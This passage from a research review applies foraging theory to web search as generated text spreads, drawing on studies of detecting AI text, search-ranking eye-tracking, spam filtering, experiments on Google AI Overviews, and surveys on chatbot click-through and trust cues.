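But this skill may not last. One of the five experienced workers caught 87% of the articles by GPT-4o, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none when o1-pro had instructions to sound more human. This worker had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author, and a model can imitate informality. The other four adapted well, but the study only tested models from 2024, and readers now see text from much newer ones. The researchers also found one very accurate worker and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so the five are not a random sample of people who use AI for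 writing.

### Machine-written and wrong

The aspirin patient needs to know whether a page is right, and even perfect recognition of generated text would be of limited use for that. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) criticise earlier studies for asking people only whether a text is "real" or "fake", since a machine-written paraphrase of a true story is not misinformation. They had participants rate news items on two separate scales, one from machine to human and one from fake to legitimate. Average ratings on the machine-to-human scale did not differ significantly between human and generated items, but this is weak evidence because about 98% of the items were generated. The reported numbers also conflict, since 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people average about two each, but the paper gives a median of 12. Even so, using two scales is better than asking only whether a text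 is real or fake.

Knowing whether a person or a machine wrote a page may help little in judging its accuracy. In a made-up set of 100 pages, half are generated, and 30% of the generated pages and 20% of the human-written ones are wrong. A reader who could identify every generated page and refused to read any would lower their share of wrong pages from 25% to 20%. They would avoid 15 wrong pages but also miss 35 right ones. Of the right pages, 53% would be human-written, compared with 40% of the wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.3. If the reader could tell human from machine 59% of the time, like Kalashnikova and colleagues' participants, right pages would be only 1.05 times as likely as wrong ones to be judged human-written.

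The gap in accuracy between human and generated pages may be smaller than in this example, or larger on some subjects. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant rise in factual errors as generated text spread, which gives some reason to doubt that the gap is large across the web as a whole. If generated pages were more accurate than human ones on a subject, avoiding them would leave the reader worse informed.

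Wang and colleagues found that readers sometimes preferred generated text to human writing, particularly when they weren't sure where it came from. In several studies Ramos reviewed, evaluators of application statements and academic manuscripts rated the generated ones more highly. Ramos concludes that evaluators should stop treating polished prose as evidence of an applicant's ability and look for facts they can verify. Readers of health pages could also look for facts they can verify, although checking them takes time that these readers were trying to save.

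Writers and companies can also shape text to suit whatever readers trust. Jeff Hancock, who worked on the six early experiments, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that AI could come across as "more human than human" because developers can optimise its language around people's assumptions. This raises the false-alarm rate in the formula for any cue that consists only of wording.

### Predictions

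As poor pages multiply, searchers should narrow their choices to sources that are easy to recognise, if they behave roughly as the diet model and signal detection theory imply. They would visit sites they already know by name more often and unfamiliar sites less often, even good ones. An AI assistant is also easy to recognise and spares people the work of sorting pages, so the model is compatible with a move towards assistants as well as towards communities and official sites. To predict which of these options people will choose, we would also need to know how accurate they believe each one to be.

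Searchers should also switch from cues that are easy to copy, such as fluent prose and a professional layout, to cues that are harder to fake. How soon they switch should depend on feedback. Someone who follows wrong instructions for changing a phone setting finds out within a minute, whereas the aspirin patient may never find out. People should therefore stop trusting the easily copied cues sooner when looking for practical instructions than when looking for medical advice, even though medical mistakes do more harm. If they keep relying on polish in both cases, they are adapting less well than the theory assumes.

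When good material becomes scarce or hard to find, people should accept poorer material. This seems to contradict the prediction that they will read more selectively, so the theory must specify when each prediction applies to be testable. The difference should depend on whether the searcher knows of a good source that is easy to reach, which means the same person should be more selective for some questions than for others. Someone with a question about a common drug can go straight to the FDA or a hospital site and ignore everything else. Someone with an obscure fault in an old printer may have no such site, and should be willing to read almost anything that mentions the model number.

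## How people behaved when search results and email filled with junk

People dealt with large amounts of junk online long before language models could write it. In the early 2000s, spam, or unwanted bulk email, grew until it outnumbered real messages. By 2010, companies were filling search results with articles that freelancers wrote cheaply and in bulk to attract visitors. When a source gets worse, people can examine each item more closely, keep to senders and sites they know, rely on a filter, or use the source less. People have done all four to some extent, but the evidence is strongest for their reliance on filters.

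### Looking harder at a bad ranking

Several researchers have tested how people cope with bad results by secretly rearranging a search page. Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues (*In Google we trust*, 2007) tracked the eyes of 22 students as they carried out ten searches. Some students saw Google's results in the usual order, some saw the top two swapped, and the rest saw all ten in reverse. Students with poorer rankings examined the results more closely but still succeeded less often.

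Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, used what appears to be the same experiment to work out why the students clicked where they did. Independent judges rated how relevant each result looked. The researchers then counted the cases, on the normal and swapped pages together, in which a student clicked only one of the top two results. When the judges preferred the top result, students clicked it in 34 of 36 cases. When the judges preferred the second result, students still clicked the top one in 15 of 24 cases. When the judges saw no difference, students clicked the top one in 20 of 24. The researchers called this a trust bias, because the students seemed to give Google's ranking some weight beyond what they could see for themselves.

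On pages that listed the results in reverse order, the average position of a clicked result rose from 2.66 to 4.03. If the students had ignored position and clicked the same results as before, it would have risen to about 8.3, so they adjusted for only about a quarter of the reversal.

Joachims and colleagues also described a quality bias, in which people click on less relevant results when the surrounding ones are worse. The diet model predicts this too, since a mediocre page is worth reading when there is nothing better. But the evidence for the bias is weak, because the comparison included only clicks on the top five positions. On a reversed page, those positions held the five results Google ranked lowest, so the students could hardly have clicked on anything good there. Some students did hold out for something better, since clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

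*We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago* (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018) reports a 2016 replication study with 25 students in Germany. The table shows averages for each search task.

| Order of results | Seconds on the results page | Times the eyes stopped on the page | Results clicked | First clicks that went to Google's top result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 16.5 | 56.9 | 1.4 | about 80% |
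| Top two swapped | 23.4 | 79.6 | 1.4 | about 55% |
| Reversed | 37.6 | 140.4 | 2.1 | about 50% |

The German students also spent longer on bad rankings, and position still guided where they looked. But relevance had a much larger effect than position on what they clicked. Half of the first clicks on reversed pages went to the result Google had ranked first, even though it was now at the bottom.

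This could mean people had become better at searching in the decade or so between the experiments, as Schultheiß and colleagues suggest. They also point out that most of their participants were studying library and information management or something similar, and had probably taken courses on web searching. The way they measured relevance may also have contributed, because participants rated the results themselves after each task, whereas the original study used outside judges. Schultheiß and colleagues consider this an improvement, but a student who had just found the answer on a page may have rated it as more relevant for that reason.

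With about eight students in each group, an experiment like this can detect a large effect, such as the doubling of time spent on the page, but provides little evidence about smaller ones. The rise from 1.4 to 2.1 clicks was not statistically significant, and 25 people are too few to tell whether it was chance. The American samples were even smaller, with usable eye-tracking data from only 16 of the 22 students, and the test for trust bias treated each click as independent although a few people made all of them. The stronger evidence is that students in two countries, about a decade apart, spent longer on bad rankings. Whether position or relevance matters more for clicks remains unsettled.

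Closer scrutiny may fail because people don't look far enough down the page. In *An Eye Tracking Study of the Effect of Target Rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) gave 18 adults 12 tasks each and moved the best result to different positions. Participants clicked it on their first visit to the page 84% of the time when it was at the top, but about 11% of the time when it was eighth. With the best result in eighth place, they looked at more results and took longer over the task, but often didn't see it. However, when they were looking for a fact and the best result was second, 17 of the 18 looked at it and only six clicked it.

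A later experiment seems to contradict this. Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Patterns of Search Result Examination*, tracked the eyes of 35 students searching for simple facts. On most of the test pages, only one of the ten results led to the right answer. Students who saw that result were very likely to click it, wherever it was on the page. The wrong results may explain the difference between the two studies. Abualsaud and Smucker chose pages that shared words with the question but were obviously about something else, such as a book with a similar title. Guan and Cutrell used the results a real search engine returned for the query, which were probably more plausible. If so, people can overrule a ranking when the bad results are easy to recognise, but tend to defer to it otherwise.

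Abualsaud and Smucker also found that people gave up sooner after typing a weak query, one they might have expected to fail. After such a query, people were more likely to try new words if the top three results were irrelevant. This fits the theory's rule for leaving a patch, because people can expect less from the results of a poor query.

These experiments all tested whether people could find a relevant page. None included a relevant page with a false answer, which is the danger for someone checking whether ibuprofen is safe with aspirin. Success rates would probably be lower with such pages, since people can't tell which page is wrong by looking longer at a list of titles and snippets.

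### How email survived spam

The evidence on email comes from much larger samples, and from people dealing with junk in daily life. *Spam* (Fallows, 2003) reported on a telephone survey of 2,200 American adults, 1,380 of whom used the internet. A quarter of email users said spam had made them use email less, and 52% said it had made them trust email less. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had warned Congress that spam was about to kill email, the internet's most popular use.

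The Pew Research Center, whose internet project had commissioned that survey, asked similar questions three more times. The table combines figures from Fallows with those from two Pew publications, *Email users get more spam* (2005) and *Spam 2007* (2007).

| Share of US email users who said that they | June 2003 | Early 2004 | Early 2005 | Early 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| used email less because of spam | 25% | 29% | 22% | 19% |
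| trusted email less because of spam | 52% | 62% | 53% | 55% |
| had a filter from their provider or employer | not given | not given | 65% | 71% |
| had clicked a link in spam to find out more | 33% | not given | not given | 23% |

Few people seem to have given up email. The surveys of email users would have missed anyone who had, but 91% of internet users used email in February 2003 and again in 2007. In 2007, 37% of email users who called spam a big problem said they used email less because of it, compared with 15% of other users.

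Between 2003 and 2007, the share of people who said spam had reduced their trust in email rose slightly, while the share who had cut back on using it fell. These figures show that many people kept using email after losing some of their trust in it. Email was too useful to abandon, and a wanted message from a colleague was as reliable as before. The figures don't show that trust stayed low, because someone who lost some trust in 2003 could truthfully give the same answer four years later.

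Email use most likely recovered because filters improved. According to MessageLabs, a filtering company that Pew cites, spam rose from 40% of all email in 2003 to 73% in an average month of 2004, so the number of spam messages for each real one quadrupled. Yet in early 2005 only 28% of people with personal accounts said they were getting more spam than a year before, and 22% said they were getting less. Pew suggested that filters or more careful users might explain the difference. Pew's data make filters the likelier explanation, because users had barely changed their habits. The share who avoided posting their address on websites had fallen from 69% to 64%.

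Filters were only part of the reason spam came to bother people less. Pew first pointed to a drop in pornographic spam, which users found especially offensive. The share of users who had received it fell from 71% in early 2004 to 52% in 2007. People also learned to click on fewer links in spam, and the share who had bought something from an unsolicited email fell from 7% in 2003 to 4% in 2007. Nobody ran an experiment that could separate these influences, and Pew interviewed different people each time.

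In 2003, 30% of email users worried that a filter might block messages they wanted. By 2007, 46% of users said they never or almost never looked in their spam folder. Relying on the filter is reasonable if it rarely makes mistakes, since it saves people the effort of recognizing each junk message and checking the folder would bring that effort back. But someone who never checks won't find out if the filter gets worse.

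### Content farms and Google's filter

Search engines had a similar problem with content farms, websites that paid freelancers small fees to write large numbers of articles on whatever people were searching for. The articles were written by humans and often on topic, so a search engine that matched words and counted links could easily rank them highly. In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to demote sites with thin or copied content, an update that became known as Panda. As with spam, users didn't have to learn to recognise content farms because a company changed what they saw.

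Google has had to do this many times. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) studied a newer version of the problem, pages of product recommendations that earn their owners a commission. They ran 7,392 searches such as "best headphones" on Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which shows Google's results. They repeated them about every two weeks for most of a year, ending in September 2023, and examined the top 20 results each time.

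Pages with affiliate links, which pay the site's owner when a reader follows them and buys something, made up 29% of the results from Startpage, 41% from DuckDuckGo and 42% from Bing, but only 2.35% of a large collection of popular web pages. Most of that gap is natural, since someone who searches for the best headphones wants reviews, and many reviews carry such links. A fairer comparison is a simple research search engine that matched words in the same collection, where the share was 18% for the same queries. Something about commercial search results seems to have raised the share further, probably site owners' efforts to rank well in them.

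An affiliate link doesn't make a review dishonest, so the researchers also sorted the sites that appeared most often into categories by hand. They classed 9% of these sites on Startpage as spam, compared with 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo. The two researchers who did the sorting agreed on about three quarters of the sites. Many of their disagreements were about whether a site was a magazine or a mass producer of low-effort reviews, and they gave disputed sites the benefit of the doubt.

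Spam sites often disappeared from Startpage's results soon after Google updated its ranking, but pages with many affiliate links slowly became more common again between updates. Bing's results improved the most. The number of affiliate links that put a page in Bing's top 5% fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023. But the pages' vocabulary became more repetitive on all three search engines, so the text may have got worse even as the number of links fell. Bevendorff and colleagues expect generated text to make spam even harder to tell from harmless content.

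*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) gives less reason to think that the updates help. It covered a period with three general updates and two aimed at spam, and found no large effect on the average quality of the sites Google showed, though only about 36% of the links returned for a query in October 2023 were still there the following March. An average can hide improvements for particular kinds of query, and Bevendorff and colleagues looked only at product reviews, where the money to be made from ranking well is unusually obvious. Neither study suggests that Google has solved the spam problem, and it was still issuing spam updates in August and September 2026, according to *User First Intelligence* (2026).

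### Names that people already know

The diet model predicts that as junk multiplies, people will keep to sources they can recognise at once. In Fallows's survey of email users, almost 90% said they identified spam from the sender or subject line, and 86% usually deleted it immediately. Spammers knew this, and when the Federal Trade Commission examined 1,000 spam messages, it found a false sender line in a third of them and a false subject line in 22%.

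Searchers also favour familiar sites. *Domain bias in web search* (Ieong, Mishra and colleagues, 2012) found that people tend to think a page is more relevant just because it comes from a particular site. The mix of sites that a search engine showed changed over time, but the mix that people clicked changed less. *Large Scale Log Analysis of Individuals' Domain Preferences in Web Search* (Tyler, Bailey and colleagues, 2015) used two months of search and browsing records to examine how often people returned to the same sites. It found that individuals had their own favourites, and that these preferences were stronger in searching than in browsing.

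These studies show that people preferred familiar sites, but not that junk caused the preference. People may prefer a familiar site because they know where to find things on it or because it has served them well before. To test the theory's prediction, researchers would need to check whether people rely more on familiar sites for topics where search results have got worse.

Adding "reddit" to a query looks more like a response to junk. Reddit is a collection of discussion forums, and people who add its name to a Google search are trying to exclude most of the web. When the technology site Android Authority asked its readers whether they did this, over half of some 2,400 voters chose "sometimes" and almost 14% chose "always". Almost 28% said an ordinary search was enough, and only 2.6% said they added the name of a different site. Technology readers who choose to answer such a poll are not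 typical searchers, so the share in the general population could be far lower. Judging by the readers' comments, they did it mostly to find reviews and other opinions, the kind of search in which Bevendorff and colleagues found so many pages that earn commissions.

Relying on one site is risky because its content can become unavailable. In June 2023, more than 8,000 Reddit forums went private to protest new fees for outside apps. According to Fortune (2023), people who relied on Reddit for answers couldn't get to the discussions they were looking for.

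### How far spam resembles generated content

The history of spam gives some grounds for optimism about generated content. Junk can make up most of a channel's content without driving people away if it can be easily removed before they see it. Most people kept using email without becoming experts at detecting spam. If generated junk were like spam, complaints would probably peak early and then fall as filters improved.

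However, spam was easier to recognise than generated text, which most people can identify only slightly better than by guessing. In 2003, 63% of email users said they knew spam right away when they saw it. That is their own estimate, but probably few people mistook a pill advertisement for a personal message.

A closer parallel is phishing, in which a criminal imitates a bank or another trusted sender to obtain personal details. The share of email users who had received a phishing message was 35% in 2005 and 36% in 2007, while pornographic spam was falling. Only 2% of those who had received one by 2005 said they had given the information, but victims who hadn't yet realised they had been deceived would not have said so. In the same survey, 13% of users said they had responded to an email offer and later learned that it was phony or fraudulent.

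Spam filters also had a clearer task because spam was unwanted. Nearly everyone agreed that an unsolicited advertisement from a stranger was spam, and users would lose very little if a filter deleted all such messages. But a generated page may be just what the searcher needs, so a filter can't remove every generated page. To be as useful as a spam filter, it would have to separate accurate pages from inaccurate ones, which is much harder than recognizing advertisements.

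Users could also see most of a spam filter's failures, because junk that got through appeared in the inbox, where they noticed it at once and could complain or change provider. This showed them roughly how well the filter was working. Searchers have no comparable way to tell whether accuracy is improving or getting worse. A patient may, for example, be perfectly satisfied with a search result that gives the wrong interval between taking aspirin and ibuprofen.

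An AI assistant chooses pages, reads them and writes the answer, whereas a spam filter decided which messages people saw but didn't change their wording, and a search engine ranked pages for people to read. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that places content for AI assistants to pick up, points out that such content can influence an assistant's answer even if no person reads it, while search spammers needed people to visit their pages.

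Such a filter is also harder to check. An email user who suspected a mistake could open the spam folder, as 51% did at least once in a while in 2007. Someone reading an assistant's answer may have citations to follow, but has to open the cited pages to check whether the answer reports them correctly, and usually can't see which pages the assistant left out.

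## Why people often stop at an AI answer

Many people read an AI assistant's answer without opening any of the pages behind it. Foraging theory treats this as a decision about when to leave a "patch", or source of information. It predicts that people will stay with an assistant as long as asking it another question gets them more information for their time than going to another source would. They may stay a long time when each question takes only seconds.

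### When to leave a patch

The biologist Eric Charnov, whose 1976 work also underlies the diet model, showed when a forager should move on. Someone picking berries finds the first ones on a bush quickly and the last ones slowly. According to Charnov's marginal value theorem, they should leave when their rate of finding berries falls to their average for the whole trip, including time spent walking between bushes. Leaving earlier or later would lower that average.

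For a web page, suppose that t minutes of reading yield G × t / (t + h) units of value. G is the value of everything on the page, and h is the time it takes to get half of it. If reaching each new page takes T minutes and all pages are alike, the average rate of gain is

R = G × t / ((t + h) × (t + T))

After t minutes, the page is yielding G × h / (t + h)² units a minute. Setting this equal to R and simplifying gives t² = h × T, so the best time to stay is

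t = √(h × T)

Suppose h is one minute. If the next page is four minutes away, the reader should stay for two minutes and will get two thirds of the current page's information. If the next page is 15 seconds away, the reader should stay for 30 seconds and will get one third. In the second case, the reader gets half as much from each page but four times as much per minute, counting the time between pages. The best length of stay doesn't depend on G, so making every page twice as informative would not change it.

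Search engines let people move between sites in a few seconds, so it makes sense to skim each site. Someone who had to go to a library for each document would do better to read each one thoroughly.

Asking an AI assistant another question takes seconds, while opening a source takes as long as it did before AI assistants. When the answers become less useful, a new question can turn up more useful information, so the conversation may stay worthwhile for a long time. Suppose a patient asking about aspirin gets one useful fact for every 30 seconds spent asking questions, while opening a cited page and finding the relevant passage takes 90 seconds per fact. The patient should keep asking until a new question also takes 90 seconds per useful fact.

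Checking is an even worse use of time by this measure, because opening the source of a correct answer may tell the patient nothing new, and the patient could have found three more facts in the same 90 seconds. If the patient believes that one answer in 20 is wrong, even a check that always catches mistakes is worthwhile only when a mistake would do more harm than 60 more facts would do good. The patient's estimate of the error rate may also be far from the real one.

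Often the patient will have no more questions. They then stop for the simpler reason that they seem to have what they came for.

### Growing information instead of finding it

Azzopardi and Roegiest describe "information farming", in which a person chooses a plot (an AI model), plants a seed (a prompt) and tends what comes up. They compare the shift from foraging for information to farming it with the Neolithic Revolution, when hunter-gatherers began to farm. Their example is a researcher writing about the laws of information retrieval. The researcher asks the model for a list, then for a description of each law, corrects a formula, tells the model to drop an irrelevant law, supplies a paper it missed and finally asks for a table. Foragers put most of their effort into moving between sources, whereas farmers put theirs into shaping the material. Azzopardi and Roegiest expect farming to replace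 much foraging because it yields more for less effort.

A conversation can reshape information in ways that a web page can't. If the aspirin patient takes an immediate-release tablet at 8 each morning, an assistant can apply the FDA's intervals and work out that a dose of ibuprofen should fall between 8:30 a.m. and midnight. But the 30 minutes and the 8 hours in the FDA's advice came from evidence about the drugs, which prompting couldn't produce. The researcher in the example also depends on outside knowledge. They have to know the right formula or look it up to make the correction, and someone had to find the missing paper.

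Azzopardi and Roegiest add that combining ideas can create information that did not exist before. This is true of a plan or a calculation, which the user can often check by working through it. For facts about the world, someone still has to do the foraging, whether it is the assistant or the people who wrote its training data.

If asking AI assistants had largely replaced searching across web pages, people would use assistants without visiting many other pages. In *The New Shape of Search*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) examined the browsing records of volunteers in the United States and Britain from February 2026. They split each person's activity into sessions at every 30-minute gap. They then compared sessions that included a chatbot such as ChatGPT with sessions in which the same people used a search engine but no chatbot.

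| Other web pages visited in the session | Sessions with a chatbot | Sessions with search only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 19.5% |
| Only afterwards | 10.5% | 17.9% |
| Only beforehand | 18.3% | 9.2% |
| Before and after, or in between | 37.1% | 53.5% |

People were more likely to stay on a chatbot than on a search engine, as the marginal value theorem would suggest. Still, about two thirds of chatbot sessions included other pages, and people more often visited those pages only before using the chatbot than only after. Many of them may have been bringing questions or material from the web to the chatbot. The records don't include what anyone typed or read, so the pages and the conversation may sometimes have been unrelated. They also leave out phone apps. Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company with a commercial interest in AI search, but they are careful not to assume that a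 session without other pages means the question was answered.

### Hiding the answer

Browsing records can't show whether AI answers cause people to visit fewer pages, because people choose when to use a chatbot. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on AI Overviews, the generated summaries Google places on many results pages. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays research participants. All of them mainly searched with Google and used Chrome as their only desktop browser. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in early 2026.

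The extension assigned people at random to one of three groups. A control group of 396 saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search, whenever they searched. In the first two groups, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal and Sen, revised June 2026) reports that when an AI Overview appeared, it cut clicks on unpaid links to other websites by 39.8%. It also raised the number of zero-click searches, in which the user follows no link to another site, by 34.5%. According to PPC Land, a trade publication about search marketing, people made an average of 0.62 clicks per search with the overview hidden and 0.37 with it showing. The share of zero-click searches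 rose from 54% to 73%, so more than half of these searches would have ended without a click anyway.

Both percentages apply only to the 41% of searches that triggered an overview. The two groups behaved alike on the other searches, as expected if the overviews caused the difference. Across all searches, the effect was about half as large. Agarwal and Sen reported in their April draft that clicks per search fell from 0.64 to 0.52, or about 19%.

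Earlier studies had only compared searches that triggered an AI summary with searches that didn't. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites one by the Pew Research Center, in which people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits with a summary and 15% without. It warns that the summaries may not have caused such a gap, since people might click less on those searches for other reasons, such as asking simpler questions. But in Agarwal and Sen's control group, the simple comparison gave nearly the same result as the experiment, with about 40% fewer clicks on searches with an overview than on searches without one.

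Websites might still have gained visits overall if overviews had led people to search more often. Agarwal and Sen found no clear change in the number of searches, but their estimate was imprecise. In the April draft, people without overviews made about 5 fewer searches than the control group's average of 98, with a margin of error of about 17. Total clicks are better evidence. On searches that triggered an overview, the control group made about 16 clicks per person over the two weeks, and hiding the overviews added between 7 and 8 clicks.

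Hiding AI Overviews did not make people measurably less satisfied. People who saw them and people who didn't both gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it. This is a problem for the theory that people stop at an AI answer to save time, because either the overviews saved very little time or people did not notice the time they saved. Agarwal suggested the second explanation to Eric Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, saying that two weeks later, people may not remember a small convenience during a search.

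Google says that people's clicks are of higher quality after they see an overview. The diet model gives some reason to expect this, because readers should drop the least rewarding pages first when their rate of gain rises. But Agarwal and Sen found that, after clicking, people with and without overviews were about equally likely to go back to the results or to leave within ten seconds, and they spent similar amounts of time on the page. About 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews would not have happened if overviews had been shown, so if those clicks had been much less useful, the averages would probably have shown it. These measures are rough, though, and don't distinguish a visitor who found the right answer from one who spent the same time reading a wrong one.

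The effect doesn't seem to depend on novelty. After the two weeks, Agarwal and Sen swapped the first two groups, and Sen told Seufert that the results were consistent among the roughly 60% of participants who kept the extension. They all used desktop computers, though, and people may behave differently on a phone, where an overview can fill the screen.

### Choice and default

Nobody in the control group had asked for AI Overviews, so the fact that they clicked less is poor evidence that they trusted the overviews more than the pages below. In the theory's terms, an overview at the top of the results has a travel time of zero, because searchers reach it before the first link. If it seems to answer their question, opening a page means spending more time on something they think they already know.

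The overview's position appears to matter a great deal. About 87% of overviews appeared above the other results, and hiding those raised clicks by 88%. Hiding overviews that appeared further down had no measurable effect. Google chooses where each one goes, so the searches with lower overviews may have differed in other ways. But the pattern fits Agarwal's interpretation that people use an overview when it is in the most prominent spot and don't miss it when it is gone.

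Before the experiment, participants rated their trust in AI-generated information from 1 to 5. In the April draft, overviews reduced clicks to other websites by about 0.27 per search among people who gave a 4 or 5, and by 0.19 among people who gave a lower rating. The difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance, but the reduction in the less trusting group was not. Overviews can therefore reduce clicks even among people who have doubts about AI. Seeing or not seeing overviews for two weeks made no measurable difference to how much people trusted AI-generated information.

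People resisted AI Mode, which replaced the ordinary results page, much more. Participants in that group were much more likely to uninstall the extension, and some added another extension that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who remained rated their satisfaction and the quality of information more than a point lower than the control group did. Ratings for ease of finding information fell by 0.87 points. The true averages were probably lower, since the people who disliked AI Mode most were the most likely to have left.

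Participants who stayed in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. Agarwal and Sen treat this figure as exploratory because of the dropouts. People willing to keep using AI Mode may also be unusually willing to stop at its answers, which would exaggerate the fall in clicks. But the researchers counted a whole conversation as one search, however many questions it contained, which would make the fall look smaller.

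Google has quickly expanded AI Overviews, which appear by default. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 real queries in 2024 and 2025 and collected results for 243 countries. Overviews appeared in 7 countries in 2024 and 229 in 2025. In the United States, the share of searches with an Overview rose from 42% to 67%. Worldwide, the share for searches about Covid rose from 1% to 66%. Because the queries were identical, the increases came from changes at Google, not from changes in what people searched for. The US figure of 67% is higher than the 41% in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, probably because the experiment recorded everything people typed, including the names of sites they wanted to visit, and such searches seldom produce Overviews.

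### People who choose a chatbot

Using a chatbot takes more of a decision. People have to open it and type something in, as Amy Ross Arguedas of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism points out in *How people are using AI chatbots for news* (2026). In the institute's survey of about 97,500 people in 48 countries and territories, 10% said they had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% in 2025. The figure did not rise in the United States or in Britain, where it was only 4%, according to the institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). Just 1% of all respondents called AI their main source of news. These numbers understate how much people rely on chatbots in general, because many other uses are more common than news.

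People who start using chatbots may not search less until months later. The UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study by Padilla, Lam and colleagues of desktop browsing in the United States in 2022 and 2023. They identified 2,041 people who had started using a chatbot at least once a week for three weeks in a row, and compared them with people who would start later. The new users' searching did not measurably change for about 20 weeks. Their searches then began to decline, and fell by 21.7% from their earlier average. Searches containing words such as "how" and "why" dropped sharply, while searches for a website's name held steady.

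Padilla and colleagues interpret the delay as time people spent learning which questions a chatbot answered well, after which they stopped double-checking its answers with a search. This fits foraging theory, since a forager has to sample a new patch to find out what it yields. But these early chatbots often made things up, so people may have learned that the answers were quick without learning whether they were right.

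The delay may also reflect which people could be followed for long enough. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and only people who started using it by about August 2023 could be followed past week 20 before the data ended. The later decline describes these early adopters, who may not be typical. Iannelli and Ai cite another large study that compared the same people before and after they adopted an assistant and found no drop in searching. It is still unclear how much people use chatbots instead of searching and how much they use them in addition to it.

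In the study by Padilla and colleagues, total browsing barely changed, but it shifted away from small sites. The millions of small sites that together make up the bottom quarter of web traffic lost 41.8% of their traffic from chatbot users, while the 500 most visited sites had no significant loss.

### How many people click through

The Reuters Institute also asked people how often they click through from chatbots to the original news source. In one report, 42% of people who use chatbots for news said they always or often do so. The figure in *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) is 4% because it is a share of everyone in the survey.

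| Where people find news | Always or often click through, among users | Always or often click through, among all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 44% | 19% |
| AI chatbots | 42% | 4% |
| Social media | 36% | 17% |

In the 27 countries and territories where the institute asked this question, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 42% of that 9% is just under 4%. The 4% figure is low mainly because so few people use chatbots for news. PPC Land reported it as a share of chatbot users, which makes them look about ten times less likely to click than they say they are.

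People may misreport how often they click through to sources, because they forget or because they want to seem more diligent than they are. The institute also found that 38% of those who use chatbots for news are "news lovers", its term for the keenest followers of news, compared with 22% of all respondents. Someone asking a chatbot about ibuprofen may be much less inclined than these users to open a source. In an article about their experiment, which recorded actual behaviour, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside AI Overviews attracted only about 8% of all clicks.

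People who click through to news from chatbots also give slightly different reasons from those who come from search engines or social media. Fewer said they wanted more detail (51%, compared with 59% for search engines and 60% for social media), and more said they wanted to verify the story or find out more about its source.

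## How people judge whether an AI answer is true

Some chatbot users say they open the original source to verify an answer, but checking takes time and many answers are right. Whether checking is worthwhile depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. People can often estimate the harm, but they have little evidence of how likely a mistake is. They therefore judge answers partly by cues such as citations, which may have little to do with accuracy.

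### When checking is worth the time

A person should check an answer when

p × L > c

Checking an AI answer is worthwhile when the chance that it is wrong, multiplied by the loss from acting on a wrong answer, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and a check takes two minutes. If a mistake would waste 30 minutes, checking saves three minutes on average, which is more than the check takes. If a mistake would waste only 10 minutes, the average saving is one minute, so checking isn't worthwhile. The break-even point is a mistake that would waste 20 minutes.

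The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If it finds only half of all errors, the break-even point doubles to 40 minutes.

A person who never checks answers can learn p, the share of answers that are wrong, only if mistakes come to light on their own, and the aspirin patient's may never do so. Suppose the patient believes that 2% of answers are wrong when the real figure is 10%. If a wrong answer would waste 30 minutes, checking seems to save only 36 seconds on average, so the patient doesn't check and may trust the assistant too much indefinitely. Someone who believes that 20% are wrong tends to check and gradually find out that the figure is lower, unless distrust makes them stop using the assistant first.

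A few checks are not enough to learn how often an AI's answers are wrong. If 10% are wrong, ten checks have a 35% chance of finding no errors. It takes 29 checks, or nearly an hour at two minutes each, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Padilla and colleagues suggested that new chatbot users stopped double-checking answers after about 20 weeks. Some of them may have stopped because the answers they checked happened to be correct.

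### Labels, links and highlighting

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested which features of an AI answer make people trust it. In March and April 2024 they showed 4,927 American adults Google's generated answers to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. One group saw the plain text and was told that AI had written it. Another saw the same text formatted as an ordinary search result and was told that AI had not written it. The other four groups knew the text was generated, and each saw it with a different added feature, which was either links to sources, coloured highlighting, a figure for how many users had found such answers helpful, or an explanation of how the system worked.

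Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

| Difference in presentation | Change in trust | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI label instead of traditional search | −0.04 | −0.14 |
| Links to sources instead of none | +0.09 | +0.12 |
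| One bad link instead of all valid links | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Highlighting instead of none | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Only doubtful passages highlighted, instead of doubtful and well-supported ones | −0.34 | −0.49 |
| Low helpfulness figure instead of a high one | −0.21 | −0.29 |
| Explanation instead of none | −0.01 | +0.01 |

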